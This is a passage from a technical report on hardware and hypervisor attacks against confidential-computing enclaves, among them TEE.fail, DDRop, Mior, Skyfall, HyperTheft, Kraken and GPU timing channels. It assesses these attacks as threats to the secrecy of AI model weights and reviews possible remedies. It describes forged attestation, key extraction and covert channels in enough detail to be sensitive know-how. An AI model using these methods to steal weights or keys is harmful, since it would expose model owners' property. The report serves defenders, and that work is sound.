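Chuang and colleagues also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode without extracting a GPU key. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. The processor's confidential virtual machine would normally prevent this, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes it as the trust anchor of NVIDIA's design. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, the virtual machine's check of the GPU no longer provided any assurance.

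The researchers demonstrated the result on two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without enclave protection. The applications used dstack, a software kit for running programs inside TDX. It was made by Phala, one of the companies behind the Blackwell benchmarks. The researchers say the forged evidence breaks TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

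The GPU's own hardware worked as designed throughout. A model owner therefore gains little from a GPU with stronger physical protection if an attacker can make the processor beside it attest to a false configuration.

### Why a forged report matters more than a leaked value

Intel's memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight two-byte weights. A one-terabyte model fills 62.5 billion blocks, so an attacker who learned the contents of one would have almost none of the model. Watching for repetition is also poorly suited to reading weights in bulk, because it works best on data with few possible values. A block of eight weights can take up to 2^128 values, and the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

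An attacker with a forged attestation report doesn't need to read the weights out of an enclave, because the model owner or its key broker will accept the report and send the decryption key. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes, the size of two memory blocks or 16 weights, but it decrypts the whole file. The attacker can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, where no software restricts their use.

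The attacker also has some choice about which machine to attack if the owner's policy accepts any genuine, updated processor. A key stolen from a server bought for the purpose then works as well as one from the server that was supposed to run the model. Keysight points out that each SGX platform has its own key, so a leak compromises only that processor's identity. It still classes this as a "break once, run everywhere" attack because the forged reports look genuine to whoever checks them.

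Secret, one of the blockchain networks in the TEE.fail research, has a market value of $57 million. It keeps its users' contracts confidential with a single master key, which all its validators (the computers that run the network) hold in SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from one validator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. The attack would have worked even if every other validator's enclave had been perfectly secure. A provider that encrypts one model under one key and runs it at many sites has the same exposure. Encrypting each site's copy under a different key would reduce that exposure by making it easier to cut off a site, but one successful theft would still expose the model.

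The researchers could already forge reports, but they took Secret's key directly to show that better protection of Intel's own attestation software would not be enough, because other secrets inside enclaves are vulnerable in the same way.

### DDRop

TEE.fail reads a secret without changing memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead drops some of the processor's writes, so that memory keeps an older value. The attack works because the encryption does not guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest value written. For example, if a program changes a permission from "allowed" to "denied" and that write never arrives, the next read returns "allowed", and the encryption does not detect the lost write.

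The attack works on Intel TDX, the large-memory form of SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory. Like TEE.fail, it assumes that the attacker controls the host's software. The attacker needs physical access only once, for the minutes it takes to install the device, and does everything afterwards in software. The $159 covers the components for one device when ten are built, and excludes research and labour. That is about a sixth of the upper cost limit given for TEE.fail, but it may matter more that the device runs at the memory's full speed, because earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

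According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider DDRop the first attack of this active kind on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Their most serious results are on TDX, and two of those results bear directly on weights.

**Reading a victim's memory.** The researchers switched another party's confidential virtual machine into debug mode, a development setting that lets the host read everything inside. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They then copied the memory in unencrypted form and restored the original settings, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. On a server running a closed model, the memory would contain the weights' decryption key while the software was using that key. An attacker could therefore steal the key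 even if the model owner had checked the machine correctly and released the key to the right program.

The researchers also started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement (the fingerprint of its initial software) with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a report containing the false fingerprint, so the virtual machine would have passed a remote check as the trusted program.

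TEE.fail forges the signature with a stolen key, whereas DDRop gets a genuine chip to sign a false statement. A stolen key can sign reports for any computer, while DDRop's false report comes from the machine with the device in it. The owner can limit the danger from a stolen key by accepting only chips it knows, but a known chip can still sign a false report under DDRop. DDRop also leaves no stolen key for the chip maker to find and revoke, although the maker could revoke the machine's certificate if it learned of the tampering.

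The debug-mode attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. An optional stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks the attack by attaching the check values described earlier to each line of memory. The forged report works in both modes.

Intel had stated this limit before DDRop appeared. In an April 2026 technical paper, Intel rates even the stronger mode's integrity protection against physical attacks as only "partial" and credits neither mode with any protection against physical replay of old data. The security company Fortanix had also warned Intel in 2025 about a potential attack using a device that could replay memory, and Intel classed that as out of scope too. DDRop exploited this documented gap in a working attack on a current server.

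### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so they can answer that they never promised to stop someone with access to the hardware. On this view, an enclave protects against hostile software and other tenants, and the customer must choose an operator that keeps strangers away from the machines.

Security practitioners object mainly to how vendors present the products to buyers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article, quotes HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, who said that buyers of on-premises systems may not realize that physical attacks are excluded. Moore has worked in security for more than three decades, and the exclusion surprised him because he regards physical access as "the entire point". The article reports that Intel, AMD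 and NVIDIA do not display these exclusions prominently. All three also recommend enclaves for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where, according to the article, physical access is among the top threats. The article also found more than a dozen other organizations giving assurances that were confusing, misleading or false.

De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers. They name three ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs. A technician, administrator or contractor could install the device. Someone could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, while the server is in transit or being set up. A government could also compel a data centre to grant access. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers made much the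 same argument a year earlier and included tampering during the manufacture of memory modules.

These routes pose different levels of risk to a model owner. A large cloud company has a lot to lose if an employee is caught with an interposer, and it can restrict and record who enters a server room. Compelled access is harder to dismiss, since a state that wants a model would not need the operator to cooperate willingly. A customer that hosts the hardware on its own premises needs none of these routes, because it can install the interposer itself.

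A vendor may fix an attack that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack, on the security processor inside AMD's chips, as outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD issued firmware updates against it anyway. Vendors probably treat the memory-bus attacks differently for a practical reason. Firmware updates can correct a flaw in firmware, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update to existing processors can change how their memory encryption works.

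### Remedies

The remedies either keep attackers away from the hardware or make the hardware resist their attacks. Measures that restrict access are available now, but the most complete hardware protection needs new processors.

#### Accepting only machines in known places

Attestation does not show where hardware is located, and Chuang and colleagues describe two ways for users to check. With location or cloud verification, the user confirms that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. With a stricter method, the user keeps a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and sends secrets only to those. Several blockchain projects began to adopt these methods after the researchers disclosed TEE.fail to them.

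Intel suggests that platform owners identify their own machines during attestation, which serves the same purpose because it lets a model owner connect a report to a particular company's servers. An attacker could then no longer use a key extracted from a purchased server to impersonate one in a data centre, because the key would belong to a chip that is not on the list.

Someone trustworthy has to maintain the list and confirm that the machines have not been moved. The list must also change whenever the operator replaces a processor, and an error can lock out a safe machine or admit an unsafe one. Public networks that let anyone contribute a computer lose much of their openness. More fundamentally, the model owner must again trust the operator of the building, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

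The method helps least where an outside customer runs the server. Google can put the identity of a customer's Gemini server on a list, but the list then confirms that the customer physically has the chip. The list would still stop strangers with stolen keys and prevent the customer from passing off another machine as the approved one, but it would not stop the customer from tampering with the approved machine.

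#### Guarding the machine

Locked cages, cameras and two-person rules can keep an attacker from getting the few minutes needed to attach a device. The protection must start before the server arrives, because someone could tamper with it in transit, and continue through every repair. It must also protect against the guards and technicians themselves. Large data centres already do much of this, so the extra cost there may be modest. A provider that wanted the same control at every customer's site would have to put its own locks and staff in other people's buildings, which would largely defeat the purpose of selling an on-premises product.

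An alternative would be a case that detects being opened and erases its keys. Hardware security modules, the devices that banks use to store keys, work this way. One reader of Schneier's post argued that protecting a whole computer would require the same mechanisms. Another pointed out that soldering the memory to the circuit board would not solve the problem, because a remote user has no reasonable way to verify through attestation that a server is built that way. A tamper-resistant case has the same problem unless it can produce evidence that the model owner can check.

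#### Stronger memory integrity

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, and it also prevents DDRop from putting a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. It does not stop DDRop from forging a report, and it would not stop TEE.fail, because its check values detect altered data and TEE.fail only observes data.

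The mode makes memory less reliable. Intel stores the check values in the part of memory that normally holds error-correcting codes, which repair bits that flip by accident. This avoids extra traffic on the memory bus but leaves less room for those codes. A server with terabytes of memory has many bits that can flip, so an operator may be reluctant to weaken error correction for protection against only some of the attacks.

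Software can make ciphertext less repetitive by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that adding them once only makes the attacker's table of known ciphertexts larger. The values have to change on every write. One version, described in a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier's blog, adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. That would double the memory required, so a terabyte of weights would fill the two terabytes of main memory in Google's certified Gemini server. A program could protect only its keys this way with negligible overhead, but its developers would have to find every place where a key or something derived from it reaches memory. The method also doesn't stop an attacker from replaying old data, because an old block with its old counter is still valid.

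A complete remedy would combine encryption whose output never repeats with a check that each value read from memory is the last one written. Early SGX had both, but only for a small amount of memory. "Battering RAM" says that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into making such protection work at server scale, and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Even if Intel or AMD announced a suitable design soon, providers would have to replace their processors to use it.

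### Electromagnetic leakage from GPUs

Better memory encryption would not hide the physical effects of the calculation. A GPU's power draw varies slightly with the numbers it processes, which changes the radio signals it emits. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these signals reveal about a model's weights. It targeted the tensor cores, the units in NVIDIA GPUs that perform most of the computation in large language models. Earlier research had recovered weights only from the GPU's general-purpose units.

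Their most complete result required a sensor right next to the chip. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They simplified the task by choosing inputs that isolated one weight at a time. Recovering a weight took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, compared with millions in earlier work. Combining several signals reduced the number to about 10,000 for one weight.

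The 288 weights are very few compared with a language model's. The adapter for a single matrix in the earlier LoRA example has 262,144 numbers, about 900 times as many, and the matrix it corrects has over 67 million. Horvath and colleagues also explain that the chosen-input trick does not carry over to language models, because these models first convert each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker cannot set freely.

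The second experiment used the language model Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. The researchers placed an antenna a metre away, behind glass, and made 2 million recordings. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and was looking for the eighth, which left 5,106 plausible values. In tests on three of the model's matrices, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth.

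Without the seven known neighbours, the search becomes much harder. Horvath and colleagues estimate its difficulty at up to 44 bits per weight:

2^44 ≈ 17.6 trillion combinations, compared with 5,106

An attacker would have to repeat that search for every weight, and Llama 3.2 1B has about a billion. The largest closed models have hundreds of times as many and run across many GPUs. The researchers say that exploiting the signals at a distance is not yet practical and that extracting a full model remains challenging even at close range.

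Kraken is a more immediate concern for adapters than for base weights. If a customer has adapted an open-weight model with LoRA, an attacker already knows the base and needs only the adapter, whereas with a closed model the attacker has to recover the base weights too. Less detailed information is much easier to get. The signals clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, and they also varied with the number of requests it was processing at once.

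Neither experiment used a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. That mode would not obviously help, since the GPU still calculates with unencrypted weights. To prevent listening at a distance, the paper proposes metal shielding around the machine to block the signals. Shielding is of little use against someone who can open the machine and place a sensor on the chip. The software would then have to disguise its calculations by shuffling their order or mixing in random values. Horvath and colleagues did not measure how much either method would slow down a large model.

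## Attacks by a hostile host: Mior, Skyfall and HyperTheft

A host operator can also attack an enclave through the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. This needs no device on the memory bus, and the operator could repeat it on every server it runs. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against a hostile host, but researchers broke it several times in 2025 and 2026.

Most of these attacks gave the researchers keys or general access to a virtual machine's memory. Only HyperTheft, an older attack from 2024, targeted a neural network's weights.

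### RMPocalypse, Fabricked and related failures

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which lists each memory page's owner and the kinds of access allowed to that page. The table sits in the server's ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. Those entries do not exist yet when the machine starts, so AMD relies on the Platform Security Processor (PSP) to protect the table during set-up. The PSP, a small co-processor on the same chip, also signs attestation reports.

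Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, showed that a gap in the protection during set-up let a single unauthorized eight-byte write compromise the whole table. They could then read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory, switch on debugging and forge attestation values, according to the *RMPocalypse* website. The flaw affected three generations of AMD server chips, Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD released fixes when the attack became public in October 2025, although some products did not get them immediately (The Hacker News, 2025).

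The next attack exploited AMD's Infinity Fabric, the on-chip network that connects the processor's parts to memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed how this network routed the PSP's traffic, so the PSP completed its start-up routine without properly setting up the protection. They again gained read and write access to the victim's memory and forged attestation reports. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

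AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked a severity score of only 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights, which the scoring system treats as a high barrier. That requirement gives little protection to a model owner whose weights are on someone else's server, because the administrator is the person the enclave has to keep out. The score also includes a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers report reading the victim's memory.

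Two more papers from the same group at ETH Zurich describe other attacks on the PSP. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, made it write values they had chosen. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, disconnected it from the main processor's caches so that it worked with outdated data, and gained read and write access inside a virtual machine that had fully passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* explains that recent changes by the virtual machine could be lost this way.

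StackWarp let a hostile host interfere with a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, without involving the table. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a single faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit private key.

RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus have separate causes and fixes, but all four undermined the assumption that the PSP can reliably read and write the memory it is supposed to protect. The host configures much of the hardware between the PSP and that memory, and AMD has repeatedly failed to lock every setting that matters. AMD (2026) disclosed another missing lock in May that could let an administrator change the chip's routing.

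### Mior

Mior, which became public in November 2026, broke this assumption again. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the ETH Zurich team diverted the PSP's writes from main memory to a graphics card the team controlled. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table stayed empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

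The researchers then ran two tests. In the first, they turned on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and changed the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they gave a malicious virtual machine the fingerprint of a harmless one, so the PSP signed attestation reports that described the harmless software.

The first result would expose a legitimate enclave after the model owner had sent it the key to the weights, while the second could lead the owner to send the key to a malicious one. A GPU in confidential mode would not help in either case, because the weights and the GPU's session keys pass through the virtual machine. The team did not run a model in its tests, so it demonstrated access to memory in general, not the theft of weights.

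To use Mior, an attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. For the tests, the team modified the BIOS so that the chip's memory-routing settings stayed unlocked. A cloud company or a customer with its own server could meet these conditions, but another tenant on the same server could not. The researchers justify assuming control of the BIOS by pointing out that AMD "explicitly distrusts" it. AMD therefore cannot dismiss Mior as out of scope, the way it dismissed the attacks on the memory bus.

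The team tested one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but did not test them because it had no way to change the BIOS on those machines. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked and works on firmware with or without the Fabricked fix, so an operator that had installed that fix was still exposed.

### Skyfall

Skyfall, published in the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of the hypervisor but not of the BIOS, and it obtains less than Mior. When a virtual machine is not running, the processor keeps its working values (the contents of its registers) in protected memory. If the virtual machine fails to start, some of these values stay in the processor's cache. A hostile hypervisor can cause such a failure and then infer the leftover values from small differences in timing.

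In this way the team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The test was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had altered the software inside the virtual machine to pause when the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment without this change. Skyfall can also read the virtual machine's memory, but only to a limited extent.

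The recovery of the disk-encryption key is the most worrying result for a model owner. If the key to the weights passes through the registers in the same way, the host operator could recover it and decrypt its copy of the encrypted weights.

*SKYFALL*, the attack's website, traces the leak to how AMD's cache looks up data and to gaps in AMD's earlier protection against the same family of timing leaks. The attack also exposed decrypted microcode (the processor's internal updates) and memory reserved for the server's firmware.

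The table compares the four attacks that AMD has issued fixes for and that most directly affect the memory of a confidential virtual machine.

| Attack | Made public | Control needed | Processors | What the researchers obtained | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Read and write access to memory; forged reports | Released at disclosure, with some to follow |
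| Fabricked | April 2026 | The host's software and firmware | Fixes cover Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Read and write access to memory; forged reports | Released in November and December 2025 for servers |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Tested on one Zen 5 chip | Read and write access to memory; forged reports | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
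| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Register values, including a disk-encryption key; limited reading of memory | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

### HyperTheft and ciphertext hiding

HyperTheft, by Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), targeted the weights directly. It assumed a hostile hypervisor that could watch a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory while a neural network ran inside, and it exploited AMD's deterministic encryption. The weights' ciphertext reveals little because the weights do not change during use, but the network's intermediate results do change and depend on the weights. The attack used patterns in the ciphertext to produce new weights for a network of the same design.

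These weights make the copy behave much like the original, but they are not the original weights. The result is closer to model extraction than to a stolen file, although the attacker gets it by watching memory rather than from the model's answers.

The attack is a long way from today's large language models. It dealt with conventional networks of the kind used to classify images, which often have tens of millions of weights. A model with a trillion weights is 40,000 times the size of one with 25 million:

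1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 25,000,000 = 40,000

Large models also run on different hardware. They keep their weights and most of their intermediate results in GPU memory, which a firewall blocks the host from reading in confidential mode. Data that crosses the bounce buffer is encrypted with a counter, so repeated data does not produce repeated ciphertext. HyperTheft therefore applies mainly to small models that run entirely on a CPU, but it also shows that encrypted memory can reveal something about a model's weights.

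A hypervisor that can see ciphertext can also steal smaller secrets. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) leaked keys and passwords by having the hypervisor move encrypted pages to new addresses, where the hardware encrypts them again in a predictable way. For most model owners this is more dangerous than HyperTheft, because a stolen key gives an attacker access to the exact weights.

HyperTheft relied on the host being able to read memory in its encrypted form. AMD's ciphertext hiding, available on its Zen 5 chips, prevents this, and should stop software attacks like Heracles for the same reason. However, the feature is optional, so a model owner has to make sure the host has turned it on.

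Mior worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on, because it could get the unencrypted data through the PSP's own debugging commands instead of analysing ciphertext. TEE.fail also got around ciphertext hiding. The feature works well against one kind of leak, and HyperTheft would probably fail today on a server that used it, but the feature does not protect an enclave whose access rules the host has already broken.

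### Flaws that AMD can patch and limits that it cannot

Mior, Fabricked and RMPocalypse are ordinary flaws. They let a hostile host change the table, which AMD had promised it could not do, and new firmware can fix them. StackWarp and Skyfall also have fixes in microcode, which AMD can update on chips it has already sold.

A design limit is a weakness in something that works as its maker intended. SEV-SNP's deterministic encryption is a design limit that firmware cannot fix, because firmware cannot replace the encryption circuits. Newer chips can narrow the limit with ciphertext hiding, but owners of older chips have to replace them to benefit.

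Timing leaks are another example. Programs on one server share caches and other hardware, so each can slow the others down by an amount that depends on what it is doing. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) responds to such a leak by advising programmers to follow the existing practice of using algorithms that take the same time whatever the secret is and avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD treats these leaks as outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

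That advice is fairly easy to follow for the weights. In a conventional language model, each layer multiplies by the same matrices in the same order, whatever numbers they contain, so the timing depends little on the weights' values. Key handling needs more care, and the program that decrypts the weights should use a cryptographic library written to resist timing attacks and remove the key from memory right after decryption.

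A model owner can insist on the corrected firmware if the weakness is a flaw. If it is a design limit, the owner can insist on different hardware, guarded premises or more careful software, or decide not to send the model.

Model owners also have reason to expect more flaws after Mior. The ETH Zurich group alone produced RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior in little more than a year. The repeated failures in one part of the design suggest that AMD has been correcting individual settings without removing the underlying dependence on hardware that the host configures. A more reassuring interpretation is that a small group of capable researchers is finding the flaws and reporting them to AMD before attackers use them.

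Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities on one day in November 2026, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable. Google's certified server for Gemini uses Intel processors, so Mior does not affect it, but the server also depends on timely updates.

### Refusing outdated machines

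Before a fix protects a server, AMD must write the new firmware, the server maker must build it into a BIOS update for each of its products, and the operator must install the update, usually by taking the server out of service. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret for part of this time so that work on the fix can start before the flaw becomes public.

According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers reported the Fabricked flaw in August 2025. AMD released corrected firmware for its newest server chips on 26 November and for older ones in the first half of December. It disclosed the flaw on 14 April 2026, so operators of the newest chips had 139 days to update before the flaw became public. For one line of embedded chips, the fix still had no version number.

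The head start was less complete for Mior. AMD dates the corrected SEV firmware, which runs on the PSP, to 12 August 2026, about three months before the attack became public. But it did not plan to send server makers the full platform firmware until December. An operator that waited for its server maker's BIOS update would remain exposed for weeks or months after the paper came out.

An honest operator will probably install the update promptly, but a hostile one has a reason not to, because the old firmware lets it into the enclave. The model owner therefore needs a way to enforce the update without trusting the operator.

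The signed attestation report includes the versions of the firmware and microcode that protect the enclave, and AMD publishes the minimum version for each fix. For Fabricked, the SEV firmware must be at version 28 or higher on EPYC 9004 chips and version 5 or higher on EPYC 9005. The older EPYC 7003 needs version 29 and a separate marker that confirms the mitigation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode versions for StackWarp. The owner enters these minimums in the policy of its key broker, which then releases the key only to machines that meet them.

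This check should work even against some attacks that forge reports. In Mior, the researchers falsified the fingerprint of the software inside the virtual machine, but The Hacker News does not describe any change to the firmware version in the report. If the version remains accurate, a broker that requires the corrected firmware would reject the machine even if its software appeared harmless. The check would fail against an attacker with a stolen signing key, who could sign a report with any version number.

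In February, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let a privileged attacker replace the SEV firmware with an older version. If this happened after the owner had checked the machine, the owner would not find out until the next report. A broker that checks each machine only at launch is therefore more exposed than one that requires regular renewal. The owner also cannot set a minimum version that excludes a flaw nobody has reported yet. For about three months after the researchers told AMD about Fabricked, even the newest firmware was vulnerable.

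Refusing outdated machines has a cost. Suppose a provider runs its model on 200 rented servers, and the cloud company can update ten of them a day:

200 servers ÷ 10 per day = 20 days

If the provider raises the minimum version on the first day, most of its servers cannot restart the model and customers may lose service. If it waits until every server is updated, some servers remain vulnerable for the full 20 days. It could instead move its most valuable model to the updated servers first and leave older models on the rest.

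#### An example from Google's cloud

Lists of affected machines can be wrong, as happened with the older timing leaks that Skyfall builds on. AMD disclosed these leaks in July 2025 and said its Zen 5 chips were not vulnerable to two of them. In late 2026 it corrected this and added a third leak, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). A model owner who followed AMD's advice would have considered those chips safe for well over a year.

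Google had already protected its hosts against leaks between virtual machines when it warned customers in November. To stop leaks between programs inside one virtual machine, customers also have to update its operating system, then stop and restart the virtual machine. Restarting only the operating system is not enough. Some customers could not get the update because Debian, a common version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch. Google gave them no interim measure and no way to tell when a virtual machine was ready for the restart.

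If the model runs in an enclave, its owner also has to approve the updated operating system before the broker will release the key again. To exploit the flaws, an attacker must already be able to run code on the same processor core, and neither AMD nor Google has reported any exploitation. But a service that runs customers' own programs beside the model, such as custom graders for fine-tuning, would have more reason to install the update quickly.

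### Timing leaks between GPU tenants

Other customers on the same server have far less power than the host operator. They cannot change the hypervisor or read encrypted memory, but they may be able to observe changes in the speed of their own work. Two studies from late 2026 measured what these changes reveal about a language model on a shared NVIDIA system. Both obtained hints about the workload, but neither recovered a victim's weights or keys.

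*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. An operator can divide the GPU into slices and give each tenant its own. The paper found that the slices still share the counters that determine when to move data from the processor's memory to the GPU's, and the driver that moves it. A tenant without special privileges could detect delays caused by its neighbour.

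The researchers used these delays to identify which language model the neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy or more. They also estimated the number of tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6. They could infer something about the programs the neighbour ran on the processor even when it did not use its GPU slice.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require tenants to share it. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse compared with a model's weights, but which model a company is running and how long its customers' prompts are may still be confidential.

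Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, went further by giving each tenant an entire GPU. The two GPUs shared the host's memory controller, so heavy traffic from one slowed the other's reads. The researchers tested five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights and found that the length of the delays tracked the length of each answer, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match.

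They could also often tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be shorter. Balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and ordinary answers equal weight, reached 95.5% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. This works only with models that give short refusals.

The attack also failed on about a third of newly started victim programs because the researchers could not separate one request from the next. It needs a model that constantly sends data to the host's memory, usually because the GPU's memory is too small. A realistic setup with vLLM sent data in short bursts and revealed too little for the attack to work.

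Neither study used confidential GPU mode. The mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with enclave support, but the GH200 has an Arm processor. Song and colleagues separated their tenants using ordinary processes, containers and user accounts, without confidential virtual machines. Encryption alone would not remove delays caused by shared hardware, but the mode also changes how data reaches the GPU, so it is unclear how strong any remaining signal would be.

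Both teams also built covert channels, in which a program on one side deliberately sends a message to a program on the other. The faster one in *PAGE404* reached about 8,500 bits per second with few errors. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8,500 bits per second ≈ 941 million seconds, or about 30 years

A 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds to send. Song and colleagues' slower channel, at 20 bits per second, would take about 13 seconds. But a covert channel requires a cooperating program that already has the secret, so a model owner who approves software should review the software itself, not only its fingerprint.

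Song and colleagues tested two defences. A program can make its memory traffic look the same whatever it is doing, which made their attack no better than guessing. An operator can also place tenants on separate memory controllers, which cut the effect on the attacker's read times from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. A provider with valuable weights can avoid the problem more simply by renting the whole server, so no other tenant can observe its memory traffic.

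## Keeping only part of the model inside the enclave

The attacks described so far targeted enclaves that could hold a whole program or virtual machine. Phones, laptops and older servers often cannot run a whole model inside an enclave. Their enclaves have little memory and cannot include the GPU, so the CPU must do all the computation. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the resulting slowdown at up to 50 times, and *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports an average of 112 times.

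Designers therefore split the model. The enclave does a small, sensitive part of the calculation, and an ordinary GPU, whose memory the device's owner can read, does the rest. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes this as the mainstream approach. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It protects language models on mobile devices by keeping the weights in the memory of TrustZone, the enclave technology in Arm processors.

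Some split designs keep selected layers inside the enclave and leave the rest readable. Other designs put nearly all the weights outside but disguise them, so that only the enclave can turn the GPU's results into correct ones. Researchers test both kinds by trying to copy the model. The attacker's copy can range from no better than one made from the model's answers alone, if the split works perfectly, to as good as one made from unprotected weights, if it fails completely.

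### Leaving some layers readable

Zhang and colleagues tested five published methods on three image-recognition networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each trained on four datasets. Their attacker could read everything outside the enclave, start from a public model, and query the protected model, with the number of queries kept below 1% of the number of training examples.

The table shows the average accuracy of the stolen copies divided by the accuracy of copies made from answers alone. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

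| Method | What the enclave held | Relative accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers, with the others multiplied by a secret number | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The steps between the large multiplications, with the other layers disguised | 4.28 |
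| TEESlice | Small private additions to a public model | 1.23 |

None of the five earlier methods came close to the protection of a full enclave. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, an attacker who saw only the model's answers, as with a full enclave, could make a copy that was right 19.9% of the time. Using the layers that Serdab left outside the enclave raised the copy's accuracy to 93.9%, close to the 95.9% reached with no weights protected. The copies also helped the attacker work out whether a particular picture had been in the training data.

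Moving more of the model into the enclave helps, but by then there is little left to gain from splitting it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the calculation had to be inside before the copies became as poor as those made from answers alone. The average was between 82% and 95%, depending on the method, and the amount varied unpredictably between models and datasets. They estimate that an enclave calculates about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. With 82% of the work inside, and ignoring the time for transfers, the model would take:

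0.82 × 30 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 25 times as long as on the GPU alone

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the order of the steps. The owner trains the whole model on private data before deciding where to split it. By then, training has changed the weights in every layer, so every layer reveals something private.

TEESlice reverses the order by starting from a public model, leaving its weights unchanged, and training small extra pieces, called slices, on the private data. The GPU runs the public model's large layers and the enclave runs the slices, so the GPU never receives a weight that private data has influenced. The enclave adds random numbers to any values it sends to the GPU, then removes the effect of those numbers from the result.

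On average, TEESlice ran only about 5% of the calculation inside the enclave. On a desktop computer with Intel SGX, it was 6 to 47 times faster than a model held entirely in the enclave, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than one on an unprotected GPU. It had almost no effect on the models' accuracy. The design resembles LoRA, but it protects only the private slices.

### Disguising the weights outside

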